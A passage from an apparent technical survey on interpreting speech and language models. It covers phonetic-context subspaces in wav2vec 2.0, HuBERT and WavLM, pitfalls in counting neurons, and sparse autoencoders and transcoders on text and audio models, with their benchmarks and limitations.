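All these methods link a neuron's activity to the phone spoken at that moment. But a speech transformer's representation of each frame also contains information about the neighbouring phones. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, measured how wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM separate these phones.

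They first calculated a direction for each of eight features of speech sounds, such as voicing, which distinguishes "b" from "p":

voicing direction = average vector when the phone is voiced − average vector when it is unvoiced

They repeated this for the previous phone, the next phone and the phones two places away, always using the vector from the middle frame of the current phone. The direction for "the current phone is voiced" was nearly perpendicular to the one for "the previous phone is voiced", and the same was true of the other features and positions. Each position therefore has its own subspace, a set of dimensions within the larger space, that is roughly perpendicular to the others, so the model can represent a voiced phone after an unvoiced one without confusing the two.

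The directions became shorter for more distant phones, so the model represents those phones more weakly. The information also moved from one subspace to another at the boundaries between phones, a pattern that a fixed window of time would not produce. In WavLM, the switch from evidence that the next phone was voiced to evidence that the current phone was voiced happened almost exactly at the hand-marked boundary.

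In the counting procedure, a neuron that responds to the previous phone can look like a neuron for the current one. Suppose a neuron is active only after "s", and 5 percent of the frames for most vowels come after "s". The neuron is then active in 5 percent of those vowels' frames, well above the 1 percent baseline, so it could count as a vowel neuron although it doesn't respond to vowels. Counting separately by the previous, current and next phone would reveal the mistake.

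The finding doesn't rule out neurons with a single meaning. One neuron's input vector could align only with the direction for the current phone's voicing, and another's only with the direction for the previous phone's. A neuron whose input vector combines the two directions would respond to the voicing of both phones. Choi and colleagues examined the outputs of whole layers, which have no privileged basis, so their results don't show which kind of neuron is more common.

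Other networks may represent position differently. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) examines a small recurrent network that repeats words. In this network, the direction of the change from one sound to the next reflects which sound it is, and the size of the change reflects the sound's position in the word. This doesn't conflict with the earlier result, which concerns distance from the current phone rather than position in a word.

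Speaker information also lies in different directions from phone information. *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces* (2023) reports that removing the speaker directions made phones easier to tell apart. But Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, found that speaker directions are hard to identify. In HuBERT, 40 directions calculated from 40 speakers distinguished 40 new speakers poorly. Using 1,172 speakers helped only a little. Adding more directions, up to 700, steadily improved the results but also captured more phone information. A small set of "speaker neurons" found with a few dozen voices may therefore fail to distinguish other speakers.

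### Common sources of error

The programs that align transcripts with recordings often misplace the boundaries between phones. McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues (2026), in *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026*, tested the most widely used one on English. Its boundaries were off by 12 to 14 milliseconds on average, and about 16 percent were off by more than 25 milliseconds, which is longer than one frame. Chu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FA-Bench*, found that adding noise and echoes raised the same program's average error on conversations from 15 to 26 milliseconds.

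The labels can also be wrong, because the program takes its phones from a pronouncing dictionary. In the conversations that Chu and colleagues used, 59 percent of words differed from their dictionary pronunciation. If someone drops the "t" in "just", for example, the program will still label some frames as "t". Hand-labelled recordings avoid this problem. Using only the middle frame of each phone reduces timing errors. Choi and colleagues found that middle frames worked about as well as averages over the whole phone, and often better.

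Silent frames can also contain information about the speaker. Feng, Hsu and Lee (2022), in *Silence is Sweeter Than Speech*, added a short silence to the end of recordings, divided HuBERT's output into 11 parts and tried to identify the speaker from each part alone. Accuracy was 54 percent for the silent part and 35 to 43 percent for the others. Attention can carry information about the voice into the silent frames, so a neuron active in silence may be responding to the speaker. Researchers should count silent frames separately, since discarding them could mean missing speaker neurons and mixing them with speech could make the results for phones less clear.

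An uneven mix of speakers can make a neuron that responds to one speaker look like a phone neuron. Suppose a neuron is active in 8 percent of one man's frames and never for anyone else. If he supplies 20 percent of the frames for a rare phone, the neuron is active in 1.6 percent of that phone's frames, which is above the baseline. Calculating the probability for each speaker first and then averaging over 40 speakers gives 0.2 percent, which is below it. Researchers can separate the effects of gender and pitch by comparing men and women who speak at the same pitch.

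Some neurons are active for nearly all speech. The counting procedure removes them if they pass in two groups, but a simple list of the most active neurons will include them. This may explain why switching off the most active neurons in Audio Flamingo 3 reduced accuracy by about 35 points for every emotion. Adding music, background noise and silence as groups helps identify these neurons, because a neuron that responds to speech in general will be active for most phones and inactive for the other sounds.

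## Learning a dictionary of features from a text model

A probe can only find a property that someone has already thought of and labelled, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then describe the features much as they describe neurons.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

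Suppose a layer has two neurons but represents three concepts, A, B and C. Each concept has a direction of length 1, and the directions are 120 degrees apart, at 45, 165 and 285 degrees. To read a concept, take the dot product of the activations with its direction and apply ReLU:

| Active concepts | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
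| B | −0.97 | 0.26 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.26 | −0.97 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | −0.26 | 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each neuron is hard to interpret on its own, since neuron 1 is positive for both A and C, and neuron 2 for both A and B. The three directions separate the concepts when only one concept is active, because two directions 120 degrees apart have a dot product of −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero. When A and B are both active, each halves the other's reading. When all three are active, they cancel out and every reading is zero.

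The arrangement therefore works only if the concepts are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. If three concepts are each independently active on 1 percent of tokens, about 1 percent of the tokens with any active concept have more than one. If each is active on half of tokens, that share is 57 percent.

Elhage and colleagues note that this triangle is the best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare concepts in two dimensions. In the pentagon described earlier, neighbouring directions interfere positively, so the network also has to subtract a small constant before applying ReLU. With 400 concepts and 30 dimensions, their toy network arranged the concepts in small groups, such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. The groups were at right angles, so concepts interfered only with others in their own group. Elhage and colleagues suspect that such tidy shapes are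 partly specific to the toy network.

Another idea is to train a model whose neurons each have one meaning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried this by allowing very few neurons to be active at once, but the neurons still responded to several things. They explain why using a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. The model is trained on four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in one context, the model predicts the token there correctly and guesses among three tokens in the other contexts. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even without superposition.

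### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which computes an activation for each feature, and a decoder, which adds up the features' directions to reconstruct the original vector, x. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this version:

feature activation = ReLU(encoder vector · x + encoder bias)

reconstruction = decoder bias + sum of (feature activation × decoder vector)

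loss = |x − reconstruction|² + λ × sum of (feature activation × length of decoder vector)

Training adjusts the SAE's vectors and biases and leaves the language model unchanged. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second favours using few features. The second term includes the lengths of the decoder vectors because the SAE could otherwise avoid the penalty by making activations tiny and decoder vectors long.

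In the example above, suppose the three directions serve as both encoder and decoder vectors and all biases are zero. When only A is active, the reconstruction is exact. When A and B are both active, each has an activation of 0.5, so the reconstruction is half as long as x and the squared error is 0.25.

Stronger methods exist for finding the few directions that make up a vector. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), partly because a stronger method might recover concepts that the model itself can't extract. An SAE is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at extracting concepts as the model is.

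The penalty in this loss grows with the size of the activations as well as their number, so it makes them smaller than they should be. This effect is called shrinkage. Suppose one feature should have an activation of 1 and its decoder vector has length 1. If f is the activation the SAE gives it, the SAE minimizes (1 − f)² + λf, which gives f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the activation is 0.9 instead of 1.

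*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) avoids shrinkage by replacing ReLU with JumpReLU, which outputs zero below a threshold learned separately for each feature and leaves larger values unchanged. The penalty becomes λ times the number of active features (L0). Suppose a feature's encoder gives 5 when its concept is present and sometimes 0.5 when it is absent. ReLU keeps the false 0.5. Lowering the bias by 0.5 removes it but also reduces the 5 to 4.5. JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 removes the 0.5 and leaves the 5 unchanged.

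A tiny change in the threshold usually leaves the number of active features the same, so the ordinary gradient is zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate the gradient from the values close to the threshold.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses TopK, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The researcher sets the number of active features directly, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty, only the reconstruction error. A later version, BatchTopK, keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others.

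| Nonlinearity | Output for 5 | Output for 2 | Output for 0.5 | Output for −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| TopK, k = 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK at the same sparsity, and it took less compute to train because it needs no sorting. Features from the two methods were about equally easy to interpret, according to both human and automatic ratings.

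### Choosing the layer, width and sparsity

An SAE can decompose the neurons of an MLP layer, the layer's output or the residual stream. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream because it has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer has neurons, so training takes less compute. They chose the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract concepts there. The disadvantage is that the residual stream sums the outputs of all earlier layers, so a feature found there doesn't show which layer computed the concept.

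A wider dictionary reconstructs activations better but has more weights. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 features for Gemma 2 2B, 32 times the width of its residual stream. Each dictionary's encoder and decoder together have about 340 million weights. Dictionaries of this size for all 26 layers would have 8.8 billion weights, several times as many as the model.

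Wide dictionaries also tend to have many unused features. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it was never active in 10 million tokens. About 2 percent of features were dead in their dictionary of 1 million, and 65 percent in their dictionary of 34 million. Gao and colleagues kept the share to 7 percent in a dictionary of 16 million. They started the encoder as a copy of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the other features miss.

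Allowing more active features per token lowers the reconstruction error but makes features harder to describe from patterns of tokens. At the other extreme, with only one active feature per token, an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly by giving each its own feature, but those features would explain nothing.

### From 512 neurons to 34 million features

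Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. One feature responded mainly to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of the model's training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens that activated the feature, and 98 percent of those that activated it strongly. No single neuron responded to Arabic script this selectively. The feature's direction drew substantially on 27 neurons, and the neuron that tracked the feature best responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

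One of the researchers then rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. The ratings covered the whole range of activations, so a polysemantic neuron couldn't do well on its strongest examples alone. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the researchers considered a feature quite interpretable if it scored above 8.

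Those ratings came from one person, who rated 162 features and neurons, but an automatic test gave a similar result. Claude read descriptions of what activates each feature or neuron and judged which tokens that feature or neuron promotes. It was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Both results come from a very small model, so they don't establish how interpretable the neurons of larger models are.

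In 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's public models. Their three dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million features, and in each, fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the SAE had learned only from text. It also responded, more weakly, to other San Francisco landmarks.

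For this feature and three others, Claude 3 Opus rated the strongest activations as highly consistent with the descriptions. The researchers had picked these four because they were easy to check, and had no reliable way to measure how often a feature fails to activate on text that fits its description. Researchers have since trained SAEs on audio models.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 percent of the variance in its activations. The effect of the reconstruction error on a model's predictions can look small or large, depending on the measure. Gao and colleagues replaced the residual stream at one layer of GPT-4 with their SAE's reconstruction. The SAE scored 98.2 percent on a common scale where 0 percent is the result of replacing the stream with zeros and 100 percent is the original model's performance. But zeros ruin the model,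 so even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. By another measure, GPT-4 with the SAE predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the original activations predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90 percent of its size, so the error isn't random noise. Larger SAEs mostly reconstructed the same passages poorly as smaller ones did, so a wider dictionary may not solve the problem. Using the output of SAEs from earlier layers reduced the part of the error that the linear function couldn't predict.

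When researchers change one feature to see its effect, they often add the dictionary's reconstruction error back so that the rest of the activation vector stays the same. This helps isolate the feature's effect but leaves the error unexplained.

### Features that split, absorb others or change between runs

The features in a dictionary depend on its size. In a dictionary of 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. They found three base64 features in a dictionary of 4,096 and many more in one of 16,384. They suggest that a small dictionary merges similar concepts and a larger one splits them into separate features. If so, the splitting is harmless for most purposes, but the number of features an SAE finds doesn't measure how many concepts the model represents.

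Absorption is more misleading. Suppose a model represents both "starts with S" and "snake". An accurate SAE would activate both features on the word "snake", but an SAE can reduce its sparsity penalty by adding the "starts with S" direction to the decoder vector for "snake" and activating only the "snake" feature. The reconstruction is just as good, but the "starts with S" feature no longer activates on "snake", and its top examples would not reveal this gap.

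*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, includes one for absorption. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), training some SAEs for Pythia-160M on ten times as much data lowered their score for avoiding absorption from 0.89 to 0.81, although their scores for descriptions and probing rose slightly. These SAEs had almost 2,000 active features per token, so sparser ones may behave differently.

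Retraining an SAE from different random weights can also give different features. Bricken and colleagues found some stable features. For example, they found an Arabic feature in two separately trained copies of their transformer, and the two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91. But this was one of a few features they had chosen for being easy to test. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* warns that SAEs can perform well without learning reproducible features.

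Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an SAE that reconstructs activations well has also found the right features. They created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all directions were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of the directions.

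In a more realistic test, where some directions were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the directions, and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common. These percentages may not apply to real activations, which have far more than 100 dimensions and so leave more room between directions. Still, very different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, which may be why training runs differ.

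### Good scores from random networks

Features can get good scores even when the language model has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to SAEs trained on copies of these models with random weights. In many cases, the features from the random models scored about as well on reconstruction and automatic descriptions as those from the trained models. In a control that fed a trained model random noise in place of each token's vector, the description scores fell almost to chance.

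Heap and colleagues suggest that models with random weights largely pass on structure already in the text. If every occurrence of "nature" starts with the same vector, a feature that detects "nature" is easy to find and describe. Their data support this. Features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, as features for abstract concepts would, while features from random models still responded to only one or a few. Bricken and colleagues had already tried random weights on their one-layer model and found many single-token features, but few others that made sense.

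A high description score isn't evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. To check whether it does, a researcher can train the same kind of SAE on a randomized model and see if similar features appear.

Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE instead of the language model. They fixed its encoder or decoder vectors at random values, or let the decoder vectors move only a limited distance from their random starting points. On Gemma 2 2B, these restricted SAEs came close to fully trained ones:

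| Test | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The version that lets decoder vectors move is less random than it sounds. Each vector must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, but it can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to the starting one. Unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions have similarities close to zero, so a similarity of 0.6 reflects a lot of learning. The result is therefore better evidence that the tests are lenient than that trained SAEs learn nothing.

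### Comparison with supervised methods

If SAE features match the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this with probes on 113 datasets for tasks such as recognizing front-page headlines. For each dataset, they chose the best of several probing methods on validation data and measured its accuracy on new data. They then added probes on SAE features to the choices and repeated the process. The SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, but average performance on new data fell slightly.

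The researchers expected SAEs to help more when data was scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled, but they found no consistent benefit in those cases either. When the test data differed from the training data, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones. One probe, for the phrase "living room", used a feature whose description mentioned scientific experiments. When the researchers removed features that seemed irrelevant, the probes did better on two of the three tasks they tried and worse on the third.

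*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts at each of four layers in Gemma 2 models. It scored each method on detecting a concept in text and on steering the model, which means changing the activations so that the model writes about the concept. Detection scores are AUC values, while steering scores range from 0 to 2 and also depend on whether the text is fluent and follows the instruction.

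| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between mean activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not applicable |

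Choosing features with labelled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the lower score was largely due to published descriptions that didn't fit their features. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions often focus on single tokens and miss broader concepts. But choosing features this way didn't improve steering, and even in detection the chosen features barely beat a program that only counts words.

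In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that steering with SAEs works much better when the features have better labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site whose users tag each post by topic. They matched features to tags, kept the 50 best matches for each forum, and chose the steering strength separately for each feature. On several forums, steering worked about as well as the LoRA result in *AxBench*, though still worse than prompting.

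Part of the improvement may come from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher with these tags than with the published descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the gap between prompting and SAE steering nearly closed on the rating of whether the text includes the concept. But they kept only features that matched a tag well. Their result shows that an SAE contains some good steering directions, but it may not have one for every concept a user might want.

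A supervised method is therefore the better first choice for a concept that a researcher can name and find examples of. The remaining argument for SAEs is that they can find concepts nobody thought to look for, but none of these comparisons tested that.

### Unreliable benchmarks

Better SAE designs could fix some of these faults, but researchers must be able to tell which designs are better. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked the tests in *SAEBench*, first by running the same test on the same SAE five times with different random seeds to see how much the scores varied. One version of the Targeted Probe Perturbation test gave an average score of 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to separate them reliably. The most reliable test, based on the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, gave an average score of 0.80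 and could detect a difference of 0.008.

Targeted Probe Perturbation and a related test, Spurious Correlation Removal, remove selected features and measure the effect on probes. In some versions, their scores fell as an SAE trained for longer, which would mean training makes SAEs worse. Chanin recommends against using either test.

The tests broadly agreed on how to rank very different SAEs, with an average correlation of 0.44 between rankings. For four SAEs that differed in only one setting, the correlation was 0.08. Only 7 of 34 measures could distinguish these four beyond what chance would explain, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Small improvements reported for new designs may therefore be due to chance.

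### Transcoders

An SAE trained on an MLP layer's output breaks that output into features, but doesn't show how the layer computed them. A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to imitate the layer itself. It receives the same input as the MLP layer and tries to produce the same output:

loss = |MLP output − transcoder output|² + sparsity penalty

Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector that reads from the residual stream before the layer and a decoder vector that writes to the stream after it, as a neuron has an input vector and an output vector. A transcoder is in effect a much wider MLP layer in which few units are active at a time, and some of its features closely match the original neurons.

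This makes it possible to calculate how a feature in one layer affects a feature in a later one:

direct effect = earlier feature's activation × (earlier decoder vector · later encoder vector)

Suppose the earlier feature's decoder vector is (1, 0, 2) and the later feature's encoder vector is (0.5, 3, 1). Their dot product is 2.5, so an activation of 4 in the earlier feature adds 10 to the later feature's input, ignoring normalization. The dot product is the same for every text. With SAEs, the same path would run through an MLP layer's neurons, where one feature's effect depends on what else is active. Transcoders are therefore useful for building circuits, which researchers can compare with circuits made of neurons.

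A transcoder also has a reconstruction error, and it may compute the right output differently from the original layer. Gated neurons make this more likely because a transcoder feature with ReLU can add its decoder vector but not subtract it, so imitating one gated neuron that has both positive and negative activations takes at least two features.

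## Learning a dictionary of features from a speech model

An SAE for a speech model has the same encoder, decoder and loss as one for a language model, but the vectors it learns from are much more repetitive. Neighbouring frames of speech often belong to the same sound and have almost the same vector, while neighbouring tokens in a text are usually different words. Ten hours of speech contain 1.8 million frames but far fewer separate sounds, so an SAE can learn less from them than their number suggests. Researchers need to shuffle the frames, because a batch from one stretch of audio would mostly repeat a few sounds.

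Some properties of a recording, such as the speaker's voice or the background hum, last throughout, while others last only a few frames. To name a feature, someone has to listen to its top examples or use an audio captioner, a model that describes recordings in words.

### Training on frames or on whole recordings

A researcher can train the SAE on every frame's vector or on one average vector per recording. Suppose a recording has 500 frames, and each frame's vector is the sum of a constant voice vector and a changing phone vector. The average keeps the voice vector at full strength, but a vowel that lasts five frames contributes only 1 percent of its phone vector. Averaging therefore hides brief properties, as it does in probing, and leaves 1/500 as many training vectors.

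Plantinga, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Box to Biomarker*, used an SAE to explain a detector of Parkinson's disease. They had speech from only 208 patients and 52 healthy people. The detector runs Whisper Small, takes a weighted average of the frames to get one vector per recording, and predicts from that vector. The SAE takes the same vector as input and has only 64 features, because larger dictionaries brought no benefit.

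They also replaced ReLU with a mask:

feature activation = (value vector · x + value bias) × mask

The SAE computes the mask, a number between 0 and 1, from x with a second set of weights. The sparsity penalty applies to the mask, not the value, so it doesn't shrink the activations, and a feature can be negative, as a gated neuron can. At the four penalty strengths tested, the mask gave a better balance of sparsity and reconstruction than ReLU.

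It is also possible to train on single steps but choose features by sentence. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, did this with IndexTTS2, a model that turns text into speech by generating a series of sound tokens. They trained the SAE on individual tokens, then counted a feature as present in a sentence if it was active on at least one of them. For each emotion, they compared sentences with neutral versions of the same text in the same voice:

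selectivity = share of emotional sentences with the feature − share of neutral sentences with the feature

Their reason was that an emotion usually lasts for a whole sentence, while one token covers a short piece of sound and may activate a feature by chance. Features chosen this way matched all three tested emotions better than features chosen by token count or activation size. The rule works less well for long recordings. A feature active at random on 1 percent of frames would appear in 99 percent of 500-frame recordings, so the rule would barely distinguish it from one active on 5 percent of frames.

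*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) divides a dictionary for text in two and adds a loss term that encourages one part's activations to be similar on adjacent tokens and different between texts. The other part's activations can change from token to token. In speech, the same division might separate voices from phones.

### What the features of Whisper and HuBERT respond to

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on every encoder layer of Whisper-small and HuBERT-base, which have 12 encoder layers each. Each SAE had 6,144 features, with about 50 active per frame, and was trained on nearly 2,800 hours of audio. About 40 percent of the training frames came from speech, 45 percent from music and 15 percent from other sounds.

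They report that more than half of the features reappeared when they retrained an SAE from different random weights. They treated two features as the same if the IoU of their active frames was above 0.5. Two features that are each active on 100 frames would have to share at least 67. The share of HuBERT's features that had a match varied greatly between layers:

| Layer | Speech | Everyday sounds | Music |
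|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| 4 | 29% | 23% | 25% |
| 7 | 48% | 37% | 41% |
| 10 | 70% | 44% | 55% |
| 12 | 51% | 30% | 37% |

The claim therefore holds only for some upper layers, and mainly for speech. These shares are percentages of all 6,144 features, including any that never activated on the test recordings and so couldn't match. Agreement among active features may therefore be higher. The test of different starting weights covered only HuBERT. At most 3 percent of features matched between HuBERT and Whisper, so the dictionaries don't show a common set of features for speech.

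To find features for phones, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues labeled a feature with a phone if that phone accounted for more than half of the frames where the feature was active. On new recordings, they counted a frame as correct if any of its active features had the right label. Whisper's last layer scored 92 percent and HuBERT's 89 percent. This test is lenient, because if 50 active features had random labels from a set of 40 phones, at least one would be right in 72 percent of frames.

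The researchers also say that erasing a concept requires removing only 19 to 27 percent of the features. This range comes from a test in which five people said the letters of the English alphabet. The researchers removed features in order of how well they distinguished the letter "A", and retrained a classifier after each removal. After they had removed 1,152 features (19 percent), the classifier could hardly recognize "A", but it still recognized the other vowels until they had removed more than 27 percent. The range therefore shows how many features could be removed to erase "A" without also erasing the other vowels.

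That is a lot of features for one vowel, and since one or two of the best features were enough to recognize it, the information must be highly redundant. The researchers note that removing a few tens of features can erase information about gender or occupation from a text model. The count also depends on the classifier. One with a penalty on large weights could no longer recognize the vowels after 160 to 400 features were removed, probably because it was worse at using the traces that remained.

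The least developed result links the features to brain activity. The researchers tested 1,000 random features from each model against electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of 19 people listening to an audiobook. After correction for the number of tests, about 1 percent of Whisper's features and 1.5 percent of HuBERT's correlated with the signal at some delay of up to half a second. Many of these features responded to particular vowels. The test used a single electrode and a linear model, and a feature could correlate with the signal just because vowels are loud and the brain responds to them, so the result doesn't show that the models process speech as people do.

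### Naming features by ear or with a captioner

Listening works well for distinctive sounds. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues used labelled recordings to find features, including ones for laughter, sighs and whispering, and checked them against examples. The best whispering feature was far from a perfect detector, with an F1 of 0.6. They found no reliable single feature for breathing or animal sounds.

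They also averaged the spectrograms around a feature's active frames. For two features in layer 11 of HuBERT, most of the energy in the average was on one side of the centre. One feature marked the beginning of speech and the other marked the end, a pattern that would be hard to notice from a few clips.

To name features automatically, they joined each feature's active frames into two-second clips, had a captioner describe each clip, and had GPT-4o mini summarize the captions. This produced names such as "ringing alarms" and "birds chirping" for sounds that the datasets' labels didn't cover. The method failed on phones because the captioner was trained mostly on music and everyday sounds. A feature for the syllable "ba", for example, got the description "a man is speaking". Joining the frames may make this worse, because a clip made of one vowel from many speakers can sound like a conversation.

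Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, developed a similar procedure, called Audio Retrieve and Describe, for language models that accept sound. They applied it to Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct:

1. Train an SAE on the residual stream.
2. For each feature, score every clip and keep the four highest and four lowest. The score is the feature's average activation multiplied by its coverage, the share of tokens on which it is active.
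3. Keep the 5,000 features whose top clips are most alike.
4. Have an audio model caption each feature's top clips and a language model describe what the captions have in common.

Coverage matters because a short burst can produce a high average. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 for a tenth of one clip and 1 throughout another. Its average is 1 on both clips, but its score is 0.1 on the first and 1 on the second. With this score, the names matched the labels in a set of everyday sounds better (F1 of 0.60) than with average activation alone (0.42) or coverage alone (0.45). However, the score favours features for lasting sounds over those for brief ones, such as a cough or a single consonant.

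The third step uses CLAP, a model that represents sounds and text as vectors, to measure how similar the clips are:

monosemanticity = (average similarity of the top clips − average similarity of the bottom clips) / pooled standard deviation

If the two averages are 0.8 and 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the score is 6. Each average covers only six pairs of clips, and the bottom four clips may be chosen arbitrarily, since a sparse feature is inactive in many clips. The score also can't detect a second meaning that appears only at weaker activations. The paper gives the best feature in layer 5 a score of 9.17 in one table and 7.01 in another, which weakens its conclusion that deeper layers separate meanings better.

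Experts listened to the top clips for 50 random named concepts and rated the names 4.29 out of 5 on average. Names for the model's original coordinates averaged 2.13. These ratings are good evidence that the names fit the top clips but, like other ratings of top examples, they don't show whether a name is too broad.

### Matching features to labels and measurements

A measurement can describe a feature whose clips have no obvious sound in common. Plantinga and colleagues compared the 64 features of the Parkinson's detector with 33 properties of the recordings and speakers. One feature rose with spectral flux, the amount the spectrum changes from frame to frame (correlation 0.85). Another rose with spectral flatness, a measure of noisiness (0.82). Both features closely tracked the detector's output. Less flux and more noise were associated with a prediction of Parkinson's, which fits the flatter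 articulation and breathy voices of many patients. A third feature tracked whether the speaker used French or English but had little relation to the prediction. No feature strongly tracked age or sex.

The detector gave most weight to quiet parts of the recording, such as pauses and weak or breathy speech. The flux in those parts and the matching feature also correlated with the volume of the putamen, a brain region involved in movement, but not with the volumes of the other three regions tested.

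All of this evidence is correlational, because nobody changed a feature to see whether the diagnosis changed. The researchers also weighted spectral flux by the detector's attention, so the measurement depends partly on the model. A classifier that used only measured properties of the voice had an F1 of 66 percent, compared with 81 percent for the detector. Either Whisper is better at finding the parts of the recording that matter, as the researchers suggest, or it uses information that the measurements don't capture.

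Paek and colleagues linked the features of their music generators to pitch, loudness and timbre by dividing each property into small ranges and training a linear classifier to predict the range from the SAE features. For timbre, they used the spectral centroid, which is higher for brighter sounds. The classifier chose the right one of 66 pitches 75 to 87 percent of the time. Accuracy for loudness was 56 to 63 percent in EnCodec, which compresses audio, and 17 to 49 percent in the other models. Accuracy for timbre was 17 to 46 percent. They didn't report the same test on the original vectors, so these results don't show that the SAE made the properties easier to predict.

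Applying the classifier during generation showed when each property settles. In DiffRhythm, which turns noise into a song over 32 steps, pitch was close to its final value by about step 21, and timbre settled next. Loudness was still changing at the end.

EnCodec is a neural audio codec, a network that compresses sound into a short series of codes and turns them back into sound. Many speech generators produce such codes. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied how four codecs represent accents. They averaged each recording's frames, trained SAEs on the averages, and measured how much worse a classifier did with the SAE features:

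change in F1 = F1 with SAE features − F1 with the original vectors

They treated a small drop as a sign that the codec is easy to interpret. By this measure, DAC and SpeechTokenizer did best, and EnCodec did better at its lowest bitrate than at higher ones. But a small drop shows only that the SAE kept the information, not that any feature has a clear meaning. The drop can also be small because the codec held little information about accents. For North American and British accents, the original F1 was 80 percent for DAC and 92 percent for SpeechTokenizer.

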